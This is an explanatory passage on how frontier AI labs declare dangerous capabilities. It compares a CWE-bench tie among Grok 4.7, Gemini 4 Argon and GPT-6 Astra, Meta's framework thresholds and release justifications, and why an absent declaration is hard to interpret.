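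Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported that Grok 4.7, Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on CWE-bench, a cyber benchmark. According to InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the top score was 68% and the benchmark tests whether a model can repair security flaws. The tie shows that xAI and Google had caught up with OpenAI in defence, but not that their models were as dangerous as Astra. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra rests on attacking, and a model can repair flaws well while rarely managing to exploit them, as Claude Opus 4.6 showed. Comparing the danger of the three models would require testing all of them on exploitation.

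Meta's framework, published in February 2025, does have capability levels. A model is High if it gives significant uplift towards a catastrophic attack, and Critical if it uniquely enables one. Meta committed not to release a High model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and to stop developing a Critical one. A released model would therefore not normally be rated High, as under OpenAI's original framework.

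The safety card for Meta's Llama 4 models, from spring 2025, was about as short as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety experts criticised it too, according to Fortune. Meta gave more detail about Code World Model, its open-weight model that had roughly matched expert virologists. It justified the release by arguing that the model added no serious risk beyond that of other models already available.

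That argument is sound for a single release, since an attacker gains little from one more model of the same strength. It weakens when every developer uses it, because each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Google DeepMind's framework limits the problem by measuring a model's abilities against a world without generative AI. But Google does consider rivals' models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so comparing against them can still weaken the safeguards, though it cannot change the classification.

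### What a missing declaration means

A company that has not declared a dangerous capability may have a weaker model. It may also have no threshold for that capability, as Anthropic had none for cyber when it announced Mythos Preview, or a narrower threshold than its rivals. It may count safeguards before assigning a rating, as Meta's framework allows, or may not have finished its tests. Outsiders often cannot tell which explanation applies. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and argues that the evidence that matters most for a decision often stays inside the company.

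Shared tests could narrow the possible explanations. If a model without a designation matches a designated one on tests of the same dangerous skill, the difference in designation probably comes from the company's definitions or safeguards rather than a lack of ability. The tests have to resemble the threat closely, so neither the CWE-bench tie nor Grok 4's general scores are proof. Tests like AISI's simulated networks would be better, provided that every developer submitted its models with the safeguards switched off.
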